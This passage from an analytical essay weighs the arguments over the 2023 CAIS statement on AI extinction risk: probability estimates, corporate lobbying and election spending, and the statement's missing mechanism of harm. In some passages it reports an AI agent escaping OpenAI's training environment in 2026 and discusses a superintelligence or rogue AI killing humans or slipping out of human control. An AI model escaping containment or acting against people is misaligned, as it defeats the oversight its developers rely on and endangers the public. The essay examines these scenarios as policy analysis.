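2. Whatever a rogue AI might do, people using AI negligently, recklessly or maliciously are far more likely to do, and much earlier.
3. If the signatories believe that existing AI systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the companies should shut down their data centres at once and hand everything over to governments, and the researchers should call for the systems' elimination.
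4. If the signatories believe instead that runaway AI is some way off and needs a scientific advance that nobody can anticipate, more urgent harms should come first.

These critics thought most signatories held the belief described in the fourth premise, and concluded that preventing extinction from AI was not yet a global priority. A supporter of the statement soon posted a point-by-point reply on an online forum.

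The supporter replied to the first premise that humanity can recover from inequality or concentrated power but not from extinction, which makes extinction the more important problem. That does not show that the problem is urgent, so the supporter added that it may be extremely hard and that a late start could be fatal. Urgency can depend on how near a disaster is or on how soon people must begin preparing for it. If engineers expect a flood in 20 years and need 18 years to build a dyke, they must start within two years. Lazar and his co-authors were thinking of how near the danger was when they compared AI with the pandemic and the war in Ukraine. But they also supported "concrete steps" against risks that had not yet materialised, so they were not asking anyone to wait for a disaster before acting.

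The second premise depends on a particular reading of the statement. The essayists admitted that "risk of extinction from AI" was ambiguous but thought it implied an autonomous rogue agent. Supporters replied that the phrase also covers people who use AI to kill, and CAIS had named malicious use among its concerns. Oscar Mendez Maldonado, a lecturer in robotics at Surrey, told the Science Media Centre that the document was mainly about misuse by people. If a terrorist used AI to design a virus that killed everyone, the extinction would have come from AI. The premise therefore affects which precautions governments should take first, but gives them little reason to rank the danger lower.

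The forum reply to the demand that companies shut down was that they face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by carrying on whatever the others do, although all would be better off if everyone stopped. A careful company that closed its data centres would leave the field to less careful ones. This explains why a company might not stop alone, but not why its chief executive wouldn't publicly ask governments to stop all the companies together. It also doesn't apply to the researchers, who could call for the systems' elimination without risking anyone's market position. Krueger has since done much of what the essay demanded.

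The third and fourth premises also overlook a position between them. Bengio, who estimated 5 to 20 years, thought neither that the systems of 2023 would kill everyone nor that the danger depended on some unimaginable breakthrough. Someone with that view has a reason to prepare now but no particular reason to switch off today's chatbots. The supporter of the statement made the same objection by listing predictions from Hassabis, Altman and Hinton, who all expected human-level AI within a few decades at most.

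These replies do not refute two of the essayists' points. The essayists doubted that governments which neglect today's harms would manage future ones any better, and the reply did not address this. They also thought that the future of AI was, perhaps more than that of pandemics or climate change, "fundamentally within our collective control". They therefore wanted to ask whether a democratic majority anywhere favoured building godlike machines, a question that signatories who fear those machines should welcome.

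### How the ranking depends on a probability

The fourth premise tells governments to deal with nearer harms first, but whether they should do so depends partly on how likely extinction is. An example with invented numbers shows how much. Suppose a government can afford one of two programmes. Correcting biased software in hospitals would certainly save 1,000 lives. Research on AI safety would remove one hundred-thousandth of whatever risk of extinction there is. With eight billion people alive, the research saves on average

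lives saved = *p* × 8,000,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = *p* × 80,000

where *p* is the probability of extinction. Two of the probabilities in the table are real. They are the median forecasts of AI experts (3%) and of people with a record of accurate forecasting (0.38%) in a 2022 tournament, for human extinction caused by AI by 2100.

| Probability of extinction | Lives saved on average by the research | Programme that saves more lives |
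|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8,000 | AI safety research |
| 3% | 2,400 | AI safety research |
| 1.25% | 1,000 | Neither |
| 0.38% | 304 | Hospital software |
| One in a million | 0.08 | Hospital software |

A government would fund the research if it trusted the AI experts and fix the hospitals if it trusted the forecasters. The choice depends just as much on the other invented numbers. If the research were ten times as effective, it would be the better choice at any probability above 0.125%, which includes both medians. If the government counted Torres's 10<sup>58</sup> future people in place of the living, the research would be the better choice at any probability above one in 10<sup>50</sup>, and no programme for the living could match it. The example also leaves out time. If the safety research would work equally well in ten years, the government could fix the hospitals now and fund the research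 later, which is what Lazar and his co-authors meant by urgency.

### Whether anyone can know the number

A year later, Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that no government should base decisions on figures like those in the table. They wrote that a forecaster can try to persuade a sceptic with past cases, a theory or personal judgement, but that all three fail for AI extinction.

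Nothing like extinction by AI has ever happened, so nobody can estimate its risk from past cases, as an insurer does with the accidents of similar drivers. Astronomers can estimate the risk from giant asteroids without having seen one hit the Earth, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that relates size to frequency. Nobody has such a theory of technological progress or of how people will govern it. Estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, and those in the tournament differed widely. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more and a quarter gave 0.25% or less, while three-quarters of the expert forecasters gave 1% or less. The participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

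A forecaster's good record on other questions is little reason to trust their estimates of rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor showed this with a thought experiment in which one forecaster always reports an event's true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two forecasters differ on only about 1% of events, and even on those the cautious one scores only slightly worse.

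On the logarithmic score, a standard measure of accuracy, the cautious forecaster's 1% floor (*ε*) leads to an average loss of about *ε*², or 0.0001, per event. Luck makes individual scores vary far more, and its effect on an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of events. A judge would therefore need about 1/*ε*⁴ events, or a hundred million, to tell the two forecasters apart. With the Brier score, another common measure, it would take about a trillion. Yet the cautious forecaster might be overestimating the chance of a one-in-a-million catastrophe by a factor of ten thousand.

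Narayanan and Kapoor suspected that most erroneous forecasts overestimated the risk, since people who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers. They also argued that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification that reasonable people can accept, and that a guess is not enough. Forbidding companies to release their models openly, for instance, would burden many people because of a probability estimate that no one could explain to them. The CAIS statement contained no such estimate, and Narayanan and Kapoor praised it as "admirably blunt" in this respect, though they strongly disagreed with its substance.

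The best answer came from a reader, who commented under the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can say it is low either. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor had written that restrictions on AI development were unnecessary and likely to increase the risk of extinction, which is itself a forecast about an unprecedented event. They recommended policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and the reader asked whether such policies shouldn't also help if it were high. In the invented example, a government that rejected every estimate of *p* would have no grounds for choosing the research, but the calculation would give it no grounds for choosing the hospitals either.

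Forecasters add that all policymakers rely on probabilities, and that anyone who calls a risk "negligible" is just giving a vague one. They cite successes such as the forecasts of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The estimated chance of an invasion on the forecasting site Metaculus rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, 13 days before it began. But wars have many precedents, so predicting one is little evidence of skill at predicting extinction.

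Narayanan and Kapoor answer the charge of one-sidedness by arguing that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict other people's freedom. This is a principle about government, and one can hold it whatever the probability of extinction is. It is persuasive against a severe restriction, such as a ban on AI development, but much less so against a proposal only to spend more on safety research, and the CAIS statement contained neither proposal.

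On Metaculus, more than 1,300 forecasters had together put the chance of machines matching human intelligence before 2040 at 96%. Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote in their essay that if they agreed with this forecast, they would support making the safe transition to AGI a global priority, a concession that has become more important with time. They disagreed with it because the question defined intelligence by performance in graduate examinations, which they thought revealed little about whether AI could even replace workers. Their disagreement with the signatories about priorities therefore depends partly on what AI can do outside an examination, which people can measure.

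### The FAccT community's statement

In its June 2023 statement, the FAccT community avoided the argument over probabilities and never used the word "extinction". The signatories welcomed "the growing calls" to develop AI in a way that protects public interests and fundamental rights, then named two dangers: biased or inaccurate algorithms that deny people life-saving healthcare, and language models that make manipulation and misinformation worse. They wrote that researchers in the field had long anticipated the harms of AI "of all levels of complexity and capability" and had shown how to "design, audit, or resist" such systems. They concluded that "we already have tools to help build a safer technological future" and called on policymakers to use them fully.

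This does not deny the risk of extinction, and some people on both sides of the dispute signed it. It comes closest to the position of Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, who ended their essay by asking policymakers to focus on what they could study, understand and control. The healthcare example also weakens the impression that present harms are minor compared with a threat to life, since a patient wrongly refused treatment may die.

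The claim about tools is well founded for systems already in use. Buolamwini and Gebru's audit worked because they could run a finished product on photographs whose correct labels they knew. The claim is harder to apply to the machines the CAIS signatories feared, because nobody can audit a system before it exists, and Gebru and Torres themselves argue that nobody could test AGI for safety. Researchers can still use existing tools to make companies disclose their data and answer for their products, and these practices would be useful if more dangerous systems arrived.

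### *The AI Con* and *AI as Normal Technology*

Critics published a major statement of each position in 2025. In *The AI Con*, Bender and Hanna denied the risk outright. They describe a forum in late 2023 at which Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, asked everyone in the room for their "p(doom)", the probability that AI would kill everybody. The answers ranged from 0 to 90%. Bender and Hanna call such estimates "based in fantasy rather than data or empirical fact", and contrast them with the arrest of Robert Williams in front of his daughters after a face recognition program wrongly matched him to a thief.

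Narayanan and Kapoor have an equally low opinion of the numbers, but they conclude only that governments should not rely on them. Bender and Hanna, in *Beyond the Hype*, a summary of the book, assert that AI is not going to kill us all. That conclusion requires a claim about the machines, and theirs is that a chatbot is a parlour trick. People understand language by imagining the mind of whoever produced it, they say, so they imagine a mind behind a chatbot's text when there is none.

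Even if that is right, the danger of an AI system depends on what it can do and what people connect it to. A computer virus has no mind and can still shut down a hospital. Bender and Hanna wrote the book in late 2024, and AI systems have become considerably more capable since.

They also argue that people who cared about humanity's future would be trying to cut carbon emissions. Instead, they write in a passage that the design magazine Eye quotes, they see "a mad dash towards ever-larger models" that consume more and more energy. The charge of inconsistency is fair against a company that professes concern for humanity's future while building such models. But which danger is greater depends on how likely each is to cause extinction. Brennan cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that climate change has a one in a thousand chance of doing so, and says that longtermists put AI first because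 they think its chance is higher.

*AI as Normal Technology*, which Narayanan and Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, sets out a full alternative to the signatories' view of the future. They compare AI to electricity and say that calling it normal does not "understate its impact" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2025). They object that utopians and pessimists both treat AI as if it were a separate species. Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should try to reduce uncertainty and make society more resilient to many kinds of accident and attack. A reviewer for the legal site Jotwell observed that they leave room for laws against present harms such as deepfakes and job losses.

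They offer this future as the median of the outcomes they consider possible, and they attach no probabilities to it. But the dispute over extinction is about extreme outcomes. Someone who thinks AI has a 90% chance of developing like electricity and a 10% chance of killing everyone would agree with them about the median and still call the risk a global priority.

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters who expect much faster change, objected to classing some risks as "speculative" and then giving the whole category a low priority. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* accepted that the effects of AI might arrive gradually at first, but denied that this made AI continuous with earlier technologies.

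The practical disagreement is sharpest over drastic measures such as Krueger's proposal to get rid of advanced AI chips, which is meant for a superintelligence that people cannot control. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that drastic interventions designed for that case would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

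## Whether the statement served the companies that signed it

Dylan Baker called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm", which contains more than one accusation. Critics claimed that the warning advertised AI by making it sound powerful, helped the largest companies obtain rules that would keep rivals out, and shifted blame from those companies to machines nobody had built yet. These claims need different evidence. OpenAI's lobbying in Brussels, for example, is relevant to the claim about rules but hardly to the one about advertising.

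"Self-serving" can describe a motive or an effect. An executive might sign a warning to make money, or sign it out of fear and make money anyway. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington who specialises in AI, was mostly concerned with effects. He wrote in Undark that he counted some signatories as mentors and friends and thought most of them were genuinely worried, but that a public fixation on extinction would still benefit the industry. His objection would therefore stand even if every signatory were sincere. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff accused the signatories of bluffing, like a man who shouts "hold me back!" before a fight he doesn't want, although he also told Popular Science, "They mean well. Most of them."

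### The warning as an advertisement

Critics thought that warning of deadly risks, which would hurt sales of most products, could help sell AI because its buyers were businesses. Two months before the statement, the columnist Brian Merchant argued that "apocalyptic doomsaying" about AI helped an executive like Altman market it. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) quoted that column. OpenAI was pursuing contracts with large companies, and in another column, which Salon quoted, Merchant argued that it had to convince those companies they would not survive the coming upheaval without AI.

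Calo wrote of the statement that "doomsaying is great marketing", because a business that hears how powerful AI is will fear being left behind if it doesn't adopt it. He expected governments to react the same way and invest more, or regulate less, so that China would not get ahead. Meredith Whittaker mocked the statement as technology leaders overpromising their product, according to the AI Now Institute, which she was advising at the time. Fortune suspected that executives liked the statement because it "bigs up the perceived power of the technology" without committing them to anything.

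Any warning that AI might kill everyone implies that AI is powerful, so a sincere warning would have sounded much like a promotional one. The timing doesn't show whether the statement was sincere or promotional either. OpenAI had an impressive new product to sell in May 2023, but Bengio, who had nothing to sell, had been alarmed by the same product.

Two more informative questions are whether people without a product gave the same warning, and whether companies kept giving it when it put customers off. Many people without a product did, including Hinton, who had left Google by then. OpenAI also had plenty of users. Altman told the Senate on 16 May that the company would "love it if they [users] use it less" because it did not have enough of the chips that run its models, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing. A company in that position gains little from attracting more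 users, though it may still want to impress the investors who will pay for the chips.

By 2026 the warnings had become part of the industry's bad reputation. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a non-profit that monitors campaign finance, told Sledge for *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) that the companies had underestimated public anger at data centres and at inescapable AI systems "that say they will automate jobs and maybe kill us all". *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that American voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026. Fear of extinction was at most one of their reasons, but if the warnings were advertising aimed at the general public, they worked badly.

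This does not refute Merchant, because he was describing an appeal to corporate buyers, which could succeed even if it failed with another audience. It also cannot show what anyone intended in 2023. But Calo's essay names no customer or investor won over by the fear of extinction, and although his account of the effect is plausible, nobody has measured it.

### Licences that a large company can afford

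The statement proposes no rules, so the claim that it would entrench the large companies depends on what its signatories were asking for elsewhere. At the Senate hearing two weeks before he signed, Altman suggested that the government might require companies to obtain a licence and pass tests before developing or releasing models above a certain level of capability (AIwire, 2023). An American or global agency would issue the licences and could also "take that license away" (*ChatGPT CEO to Congress*, The Christian Science Monitor). Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large corporations coming before the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them".

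Licensing can help large companies because much of the cost of getting a licence is fixed. Suppose testing and paperwork cost every developer $20 million a year. A company with annual revenue of $1 billion pays 2% of it, while a newcomer with $25 million pays 80% and may never enter the market. Altman's threshold would have spared small companies with weak models, but a newcomer would have faced the full cost just as its models became good enough to compete with OpenAI's.

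Lazar and colleagues warned that the executives' proposals would "further cement their power". The technology writer Alex Kantrowitz wondered whether the publicity about AI's dangers was connected to the executives' calls for regulation, and noted that CAIS's funding was opaque. The Los Angeles Times, which reported his speculation, got no immediate answer from CAIS about who paid for its work. The newspaper also cited the precedent of social media companies such as Facebook, which had asked for regulation and then gained a say in how legislators wrote it. When companies shape rules meant to restrain them so that the rules benefit them instead, political scientists call the result regulatory capture.

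A frightened executive would also ask for licences, however, since they are an obvious way to control a dangerous technology. A reader can put rough numbers on how little the request reveals. Suppose she starts out undecided, at 50%, about whether a chief executive is acting from self-interest or from fear. She thinks a self-interested one would ask for licences with a probability of 70% and a frightened one with a probability of 60%. After hearing the request, she should put the probability of self-interest at

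0.5 × 0.7 ÷ (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 54%

which is hardly more than before. She would learn more from conduct that is much likelier in one case than in the other. If a self-interested executive would resist a strict law with a probability of 80% and a frightened one with a probability of 40%, news of such resistance should take her from 54% to 70%. Real executives can of course be both frightened and self-interested.

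### OpenAI and the European AI Act

On 24 May, eight days after the Senate hearing, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in the European Union if it could not comply with the draft AI Act (Perrigo, 2023, *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Altman Warns*). He also said that the draft "would be overregulating" but that he had heard the EU would pull it back. Thierry Breton, the EU's industry commissioner, called the threat attempted "blackmail", according to Malay Mail (2023). On 26 May Altman wrote that OpenAI had "no plans to leave" (DW, *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation*).

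CAIS published the statement four days later, and critics quickly compared the two. Robert Bateman, a technology writer, said that Altman had objected to a requirement to disclose training data and that nobody should take such statements seriously. Calo also found the threat to leave "telling".

OpenAI had been lobbying on the law for longer than its critics knew at the time. On 20 June, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) described a seven-page paper that the company had sent to EU officials in September 2022. The draft law imposed its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, and OpenAI wanted to keep its own products out of that category. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system", the company wrote of the language model that preceded ChatGPT.

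| What OpenAI argued in 2022 | What the European Parliament approved in June 2023 |
|---|---|
| General-purpose systems should not count as high-risk by default | Parliament dropped wording that treated them as inherently high-risk and gave their makers a shorter list of duties |
| Lawmakers should scrap an amendment covering text and images that could pass for human work | The amendment did not appear |
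| Minor uses in hiring and teaching, such as drafting a job description, should not count as high-risk | The text exempted systems that merely assist human decisions |

Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, which campaigns on such laws, said, "They got what they asked for." The table does not show that OpenAI caused these changes. Microsoft and Google, which had far more experience lobbying in Brussels, also wanted lighter duties for the makers of general-purpose systems. An OpenAI spokesperson told Perrigo that officials had asked for the company's views and that the law had changed a great deal since.

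The lobbying is also compatible with a sincere fear of extinction. OpenAI wrote its paper before it released ChatGPT, and someone who fears a future superintelligence can consistently think GPT-3 is harmless. But the high-risk label carried duties that included transparency, traceability and human oversight, and CAIS itself recommended human oversight of high-risk systems the following June. Daniel Leufer, a policy analyst at the digital rights group Access Now, thought the company's message amounted to "trust us to self-regulate". He said OpenAI boasted of its safety measures but refused when anyone proposed to make them a legal minimum.

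Whittaker had suggested a possible explanation for this. According to Fast Company, she thought Altman might favour rules against theoretical, long-term risks, which Congress could not pass any time soon, and be much less comfortable with rules that could soon take effect. The European record partly supports her second point, but OpenAI told Perrigo that it supported the separate category for powerful general models, whose makers would have to assess risks and disclose whether they had trained on copyrighted work.

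There is less evidence for the claim about shutting out rivals. Lighter duties for general-purpose models would have helped every company that made one, including newcomers. OpenAI's conduct in Brussels suggests that it wanted fewer obligations, which is a common motive and a simpler explanation than regulatory capture.

### Election money in 2026

By 2026, leaders of companies whose executives had signed the statement were funding opposite sides of American elections through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. It wanted light regulation and a single national rulebook that would override state laws. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) lists OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife among its biggest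 donors, along with the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each. It also reports that the network's backers meant to punish lawmakers who pushed state rules.

Public First launched some months later to counter it and supported stronger safeguards. Dario Amodei gave the network $1 million. His company, Anthropic, gave millions to an associated non-profit on the condition that the money did not go towards elections, according to Sledge.

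The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York state assembly member who had co-written the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, and was running in a Democratic primary for Congress. By Stan's figures, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. By Sledge's slightly lower count, the networks spent more than two-fifths of their primary money on this contest. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future helped defeat a co-author of the law without electing an opponent of its aims.

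Brockman paid to promote light rules, whereas leaders of the signatory companies should have paid to promote strict ones if the companies had wanted to shut out rivals. Pre-emption of state laws appeals to companies for ordinary commercial reasons, because they would rather obey one rulebook than fifty. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified beside Altman in 2023, told the Senate that companies might support a global agency for a similar reason, since they did not want to train a separate and expensive model for each country's rules. A person who fears extinction could also prefer national rules to state ones, but it is harder to see why such a person would want them to be light.

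Brockman made the gifts personally, so they do not establish what Altman or OpenAI wanted. In October 2026 Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working, but that remark does not show what he thought of its purpose.

Anthropic's spending in the contest also has two possible explanations. It may show that Amodei meant what he signed in 2023. Or the company may have expected to gain from regulation, because a developer that already takes precautions loses little when the law requires them of everyone, while its less careful rivals must spend more. Either way, the statement's company signatories did not share one interest in regulation, so a critic who accuses "the companies" of using the statement to get the rules they wanted has to specify which company and which rules.

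### OpenAI's proposal to limit AI

On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they gave human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, but a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one.

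The proposal is more specific than the 2023 statement. It names a measure, perplexity, which scores how well a model predicts text, and it ties the first threshold to whether people can still monitor what models do. But as Constantin observes, Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen if one didn't. Fortune complained in 2023 that the statement made AI sound powerful without restricting its makers, and that complaint partly applies to the proposal too.

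One test for regulatory capture is which companies the limits would hurt. A fixed ceiling on capability would constrain the leading company first and give slower ones time to catch up, so it would not entrench the leader. The requirement to demonstrate safeguards could instead favor the largest companies, which can afford the largest safety teams. OpenAI also chose the measure of capability, which it calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". No number has been set for the ceiling, so outsiders cannot yet tell which companies it would hurt.

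OpenAI reported that it stopped training and testing its strongest models for a time in September, after an AI agent escaped from the closed environment in which the company was training it. OpenAI said the pause came "at a real competitive cost". Whittaker had told Fast Company that she would take the signatories seriously when they unplugged the data centres. A temporary pause by one company is much less than that, and a purely commercial developer might also stop work after such an escape to protect its own systems. But the pause is the kind of act she asked for, and no one could cite an example of one in 2023.

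OpenAI argues that it needs shared rules because cautious developers would otherwise fall behind. Supporters of the statement gave the same reason why no company stopped alone. On 22 May 2023, about a week before the statement, Altman, who later signed it, and his colleagues Brockman and Ilya Sutskever suggested that the leading developers could agree to limit how fast the most advanced AI improved each year. The suggestion committed OpenAI to nothing unless its rivals agreed.

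### Blame for machines that did not exist

The third claim is about who caused the harm. On the day of the statement, Bender wrote that people should worry about the "real harms that corps and the people who make them up are doing", and not about "Skynet", the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. The statement refers to a "risk of extinction from AI" without naming any company or person who would create that risk. Whittaker told Fast Company that the letters called on somebody to act, but some of the few people able to stop the work had signed them. She compared this to an American president asking in a statement, "would someone please issue an executive order?"

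If the executives were using future machines to escape blame, we would expect them to discuss distant dangers willingly but refuse responsibility for their current products. Altman's testimony partly fits that pattern. Senator Marsha Blackburn asked whether he would commit to not training models on musicians' copyrighted work without their consent. He did not make the commitment, but said that the music program she had mentioned was only a research release and that creators deserved control over their work and a share of the benefit.

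Altman conceded more on liability. Durbin reminded him of his earlier agreement that Section 230, the law that shields American websites from most claims over what their users post, did not cover generative AI, and Altman did not take this back. He said that companies like his "bear a lot of responsibility for the tools that we put out" but that "tool users do as well", and he asked for a new legal framework without proposing its terms.

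His answer shifts some of the responsibility to customers rather than to machines. Microsoft and Google made a similar argument in Europe, saying that the strictest duties should fall on companies that apply AI to high-risk tasks, not on those that build general-purpose systems. At the Senate hearing, Christina Montgomery of IBM, which sells AI to other businesses, wanted regulation at the point "at which technology meets society". Such a rule is defensible, because a hospital knows more than a model's developer about how it will use the model on patients. It also saves the developer money. The critics were right that companies tried to place responsibility elsewhere, but this effort did not depend on fear of extinction. OpenAI was making its case to Brussels before extinction risk became a prominent topic.

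A warning about extinction also probably does not protect a company from blame. An executive who publicly says that his industry's product might kill everyone cannot easily claim later that he did not know the risk. CAIS itself soon backed legal liability for developers.

Calo made a better version of the argument, based more on expense than on blame. Correcting bias or compensating people who lose their work takes staff and money, and he noted that investors had recently rewarded companies for dismissing members of their privacy, security and ethics teams. He expected the response to extinction risk to be cheap: vague white papers, workshops led by speculative philosophers, and donations to computer science laboratories. That was a reasonable forecast in 2023, and the November 2026 proposal resembles the white papers he described, but the September pause does not fit his forecast if it was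 as costly as OpenAI says.

### Why the speakers' interests matter

Supporters reply that most of these arguments are about chief executives, while many of the signatories were academics with no company to protect. The Center for AI Safety listed professors of climate science and nuclear technology among them, who probably had little to gain from OpenAI's sales. The case is less clear for computer scientists. Calo pointed out that people who work on AI look more important if the public believes that it could end human existence, and that their laboratories might receive donations. But this is a much smaller interest than a chief executive's, and professors also had a reason not to sign, because they could look foolish.

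Meta's absence is another difficulty for the critics. Its leaders also profited from AI, so if talk of extinction were free advertising, they had as much reason to sign as Altman did. Their refusal is easier to reconcile with the claim about regulation. Meta had let researchers download its language model LLaMA in early 2023, and the licensing agency Altman wanted might have forbidden that. Meta's leaders may also have disbelieved the warning, as LeCun did, and their refusal alone cannot show which reason was decisive.

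A reader who commented under Calo's essay gave the simplest explanation for the signatures, writing, "Maybe they want you to believe it because they believe it." On this view, the signatories thought everybody had to coordinate against developing AI too far and saw a public statement as a way to begin. The explanation fits every fact about 2023 that the critics cite except OpenAI's resistance to the European law, and it fits that too if the company thought the law aimed at the wrong systems.

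Supporters also say, correctly, that a motive cannot make a claim false, and that thinking otherwise is the genetic fallacy. The critics' best answer is that the statement offered names in place of an argument, and people who must rely on a speaker's authority have good reason to ask what the speaker stands to gain. If a pharmaceutical company published a list of its scientists who believe in a drug instead of trial data that doctors could examine, the doctors would want to know who pays those scientists.

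People believe a tobacco company that admits cigarettes are deadly more readily than one that denies it, because the admission will cost it sales. The statement's supporters see the executives' signatures as a similar admission, while critics such as Merchant see them as a boast. It is uncertain whether the warning cost or earned the companies anything in 2023, so the signatures are weak evidence either way.

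Leaving out the signatories from AI companies would shorten the list only slightly, and Hinton, Bengio and most of the academics would remain. But the executives and their staff had seen their companies' unreleased systems, and few of the professors had. The signatories who knew most about the newest models therefore often had the most to gain or lose. The companies could have reduced this problem by publishing what they had observed and explaining how it might lead to a catastrophe, so that people with no stake in the business could check their claims.

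## Whether the statement lacked a mechanism of harm

The sentence that the executives signed names AI as a cause and extinction as the outcome, but gives no mechanism linking them. Critics complained that this left nobody able to test the statement or act on it. If an engineer warns that a bridge may collapse because a cable has rusted, other people can inspect the cable and replace it, but if she doesn't mention the cable, they can't tell whether she is right or what to repair.

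People sometimes act sensibly without knowing a mechanism. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone discovered how it relieves pain, because they could see that it helped their patients. But nobody has observed AI causing an extinction, so a sceptic has little to go on except an account of how it might happen.

### The charge in 2023

Nello Cristianini, a professor of AI at the University of Bath, made the charge most directly. In Freethink's *If we're going to label AI an "extinction risk"*, he wrote that he had met many of the signatories, who "certainly mean well", but that they had offered "no tangible scenario", only "a generic sense of alarm, without any possible actions we can take". He told the Science Media Centre that he could think up abstract scenarios himself, but that the burden lay with the people who wrote the statement. He also recalled that, two weeks earlier,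 senators had asked Altman twice for his worst-case scenario. Altman's eventual answer, that the industry might "cause significant harm to the world", was no more specific than the statement.

A week after the statement, the computer scientist Andrew Ng wrote in *Existential Risk?* (2023) that he respected Hinton and Bengio, but added, "I don't understand how it can lead to human extinction." He promised to talk to people who thought AI could and to report what he learned. His puzzlement does not show that there is no path to extinction, since people can fail to imagine a real danger. But Ng has spent his career in machine learning, and if he could not fill in the missing steps, few legislators could have.

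In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues looked for a way AI could cause extinction. Three of the four authors work at Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded, and the fourth is a vice president at Google. They asked how one species has ended another in the past and found three ways: it competed for the same resources, hunted the other species, or changed the environment the other lived in. They argued that AI did none of these, since people supplied its electricity and chips, it could not physically hunt anyone, and its carbon emissions were tiny beside those of construction and transport. They added that a superintelligence that depended on people would presumably notice this and try to preserve them.

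They also expected plenty of warning. An AI system could do without people only after somebody had automated mining, shipping, power stations and chip factories, and people could intervene at each of these "checkpoints". They did describe a mechanism of harm, however. If the whole economy ran itself, they wrote, a superintelligence might decide that humans were a drain on resources and kill them. They considered this path speculative and very unlikely, whereas Ng could not see any path at all.

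The argument from dependence applies only to an AI that is trying to keep running. A person who wanted to end the world would not mind if the data centres failed afterwards. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which hoped to bring about the end of the world and released poison on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people. Richards and colleagues accept that the misuse of ordinary AI could cause mass death. The checkpoints are useful only if people recognise them and are willing to stop, and a company that saves money at each step has a reason to carry on.

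### The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war

The signatories mentioned pandemics and nuclear war, inviting readers to compare AI with two dangers whose causes people understand. Epidemiologists can measure how many people each patient infects and how many of those infected die. They watched the omicron variant of COVID-19 infect about a quarter of the United States and half of Europe within 100 days of its detection.

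Historians can sometimes identify the single decision that prevented a nuclear disaster. Hendrycks and colleagues retell how, in October 1962, American warships dropped depth charges near a Soviet submarine that was out of radio contact. The captain and the political officer agreed to launch a nuclear torpedo, which would have been enough on any other submarine in those waters. But Vasili Arkhipov, the commander of the flotilla, happened to be on board and talked the captain out of it. Anyone who knows this sequence of events can suggest a precaution, such as better communications or requiring a third person's consent to launch, but the CAIS statement described no such sequence for AI.

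However, nobody has established how either danger would kill everyone. The Black Death killed perhaps 200 million people, by the estimate that Hendrycks and colleagues use, equivalent to four billion today, and humanity survived. An epidemiologist could not meet Cristianini's demand for a path to the death of eight billion people from the historical record either. The comparison therefore supports the more modest objection that people knew how viruses and bombs kill millions but not how AI would.

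### What CAIS had published elsewhere

Hendrycks had kept the sentence short to attract signatories who disagreed about the details. A separate section of CAIS's website gave some of those details, listing eight kinds of risk. According to Business Insider, an earlier paper by Hendrycks also listed eight, beginning with weaponisation and "human enfeeblement", in which people hand over so many tasks that they can no longer manage without AI.

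Cristianini had read the website's list and thought that only weaponisation could plausibly lead to extinction. Even there, CAIS seemed to him to mean mainly chemical weapons, which are already illegal. He called the other risks he mentioned, such as manipulated news and oppressive regimes, "awful", but could not see how they would end the species. CAIS was working with a broader idea than extinction. Hendrycks and colleagues define an existential risk as a catastrophe from which humanity could not recover. They include a permanent dystopia, so a dictatorship that could never be overthrown would qualify even if everyone survived. But the statement used the word "extinction", and Cristianini was entitled to judge it by that word.

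CAIS gave a much fuller answer in June 2023, when Hendrycks and colleagues published an overview that they have since revised. They sorted the dangers by cause and proposed remedies for each.

| Source of risk | One way it could lead to catastrophe | One proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Terrorists use AI to design a deadly virus | Strict control of access to AI with biological skills |
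| AI race | Armies automate retaliation, and an accident grows into a war | International agreements on AI development |
| Organisational risks | A company leaks a dangerous system, or thieves steal it | Outside teams that search for hazards before release |
| Rogue AIs | People lose control of systems more capable than themselves | An off-switch that several countries share |

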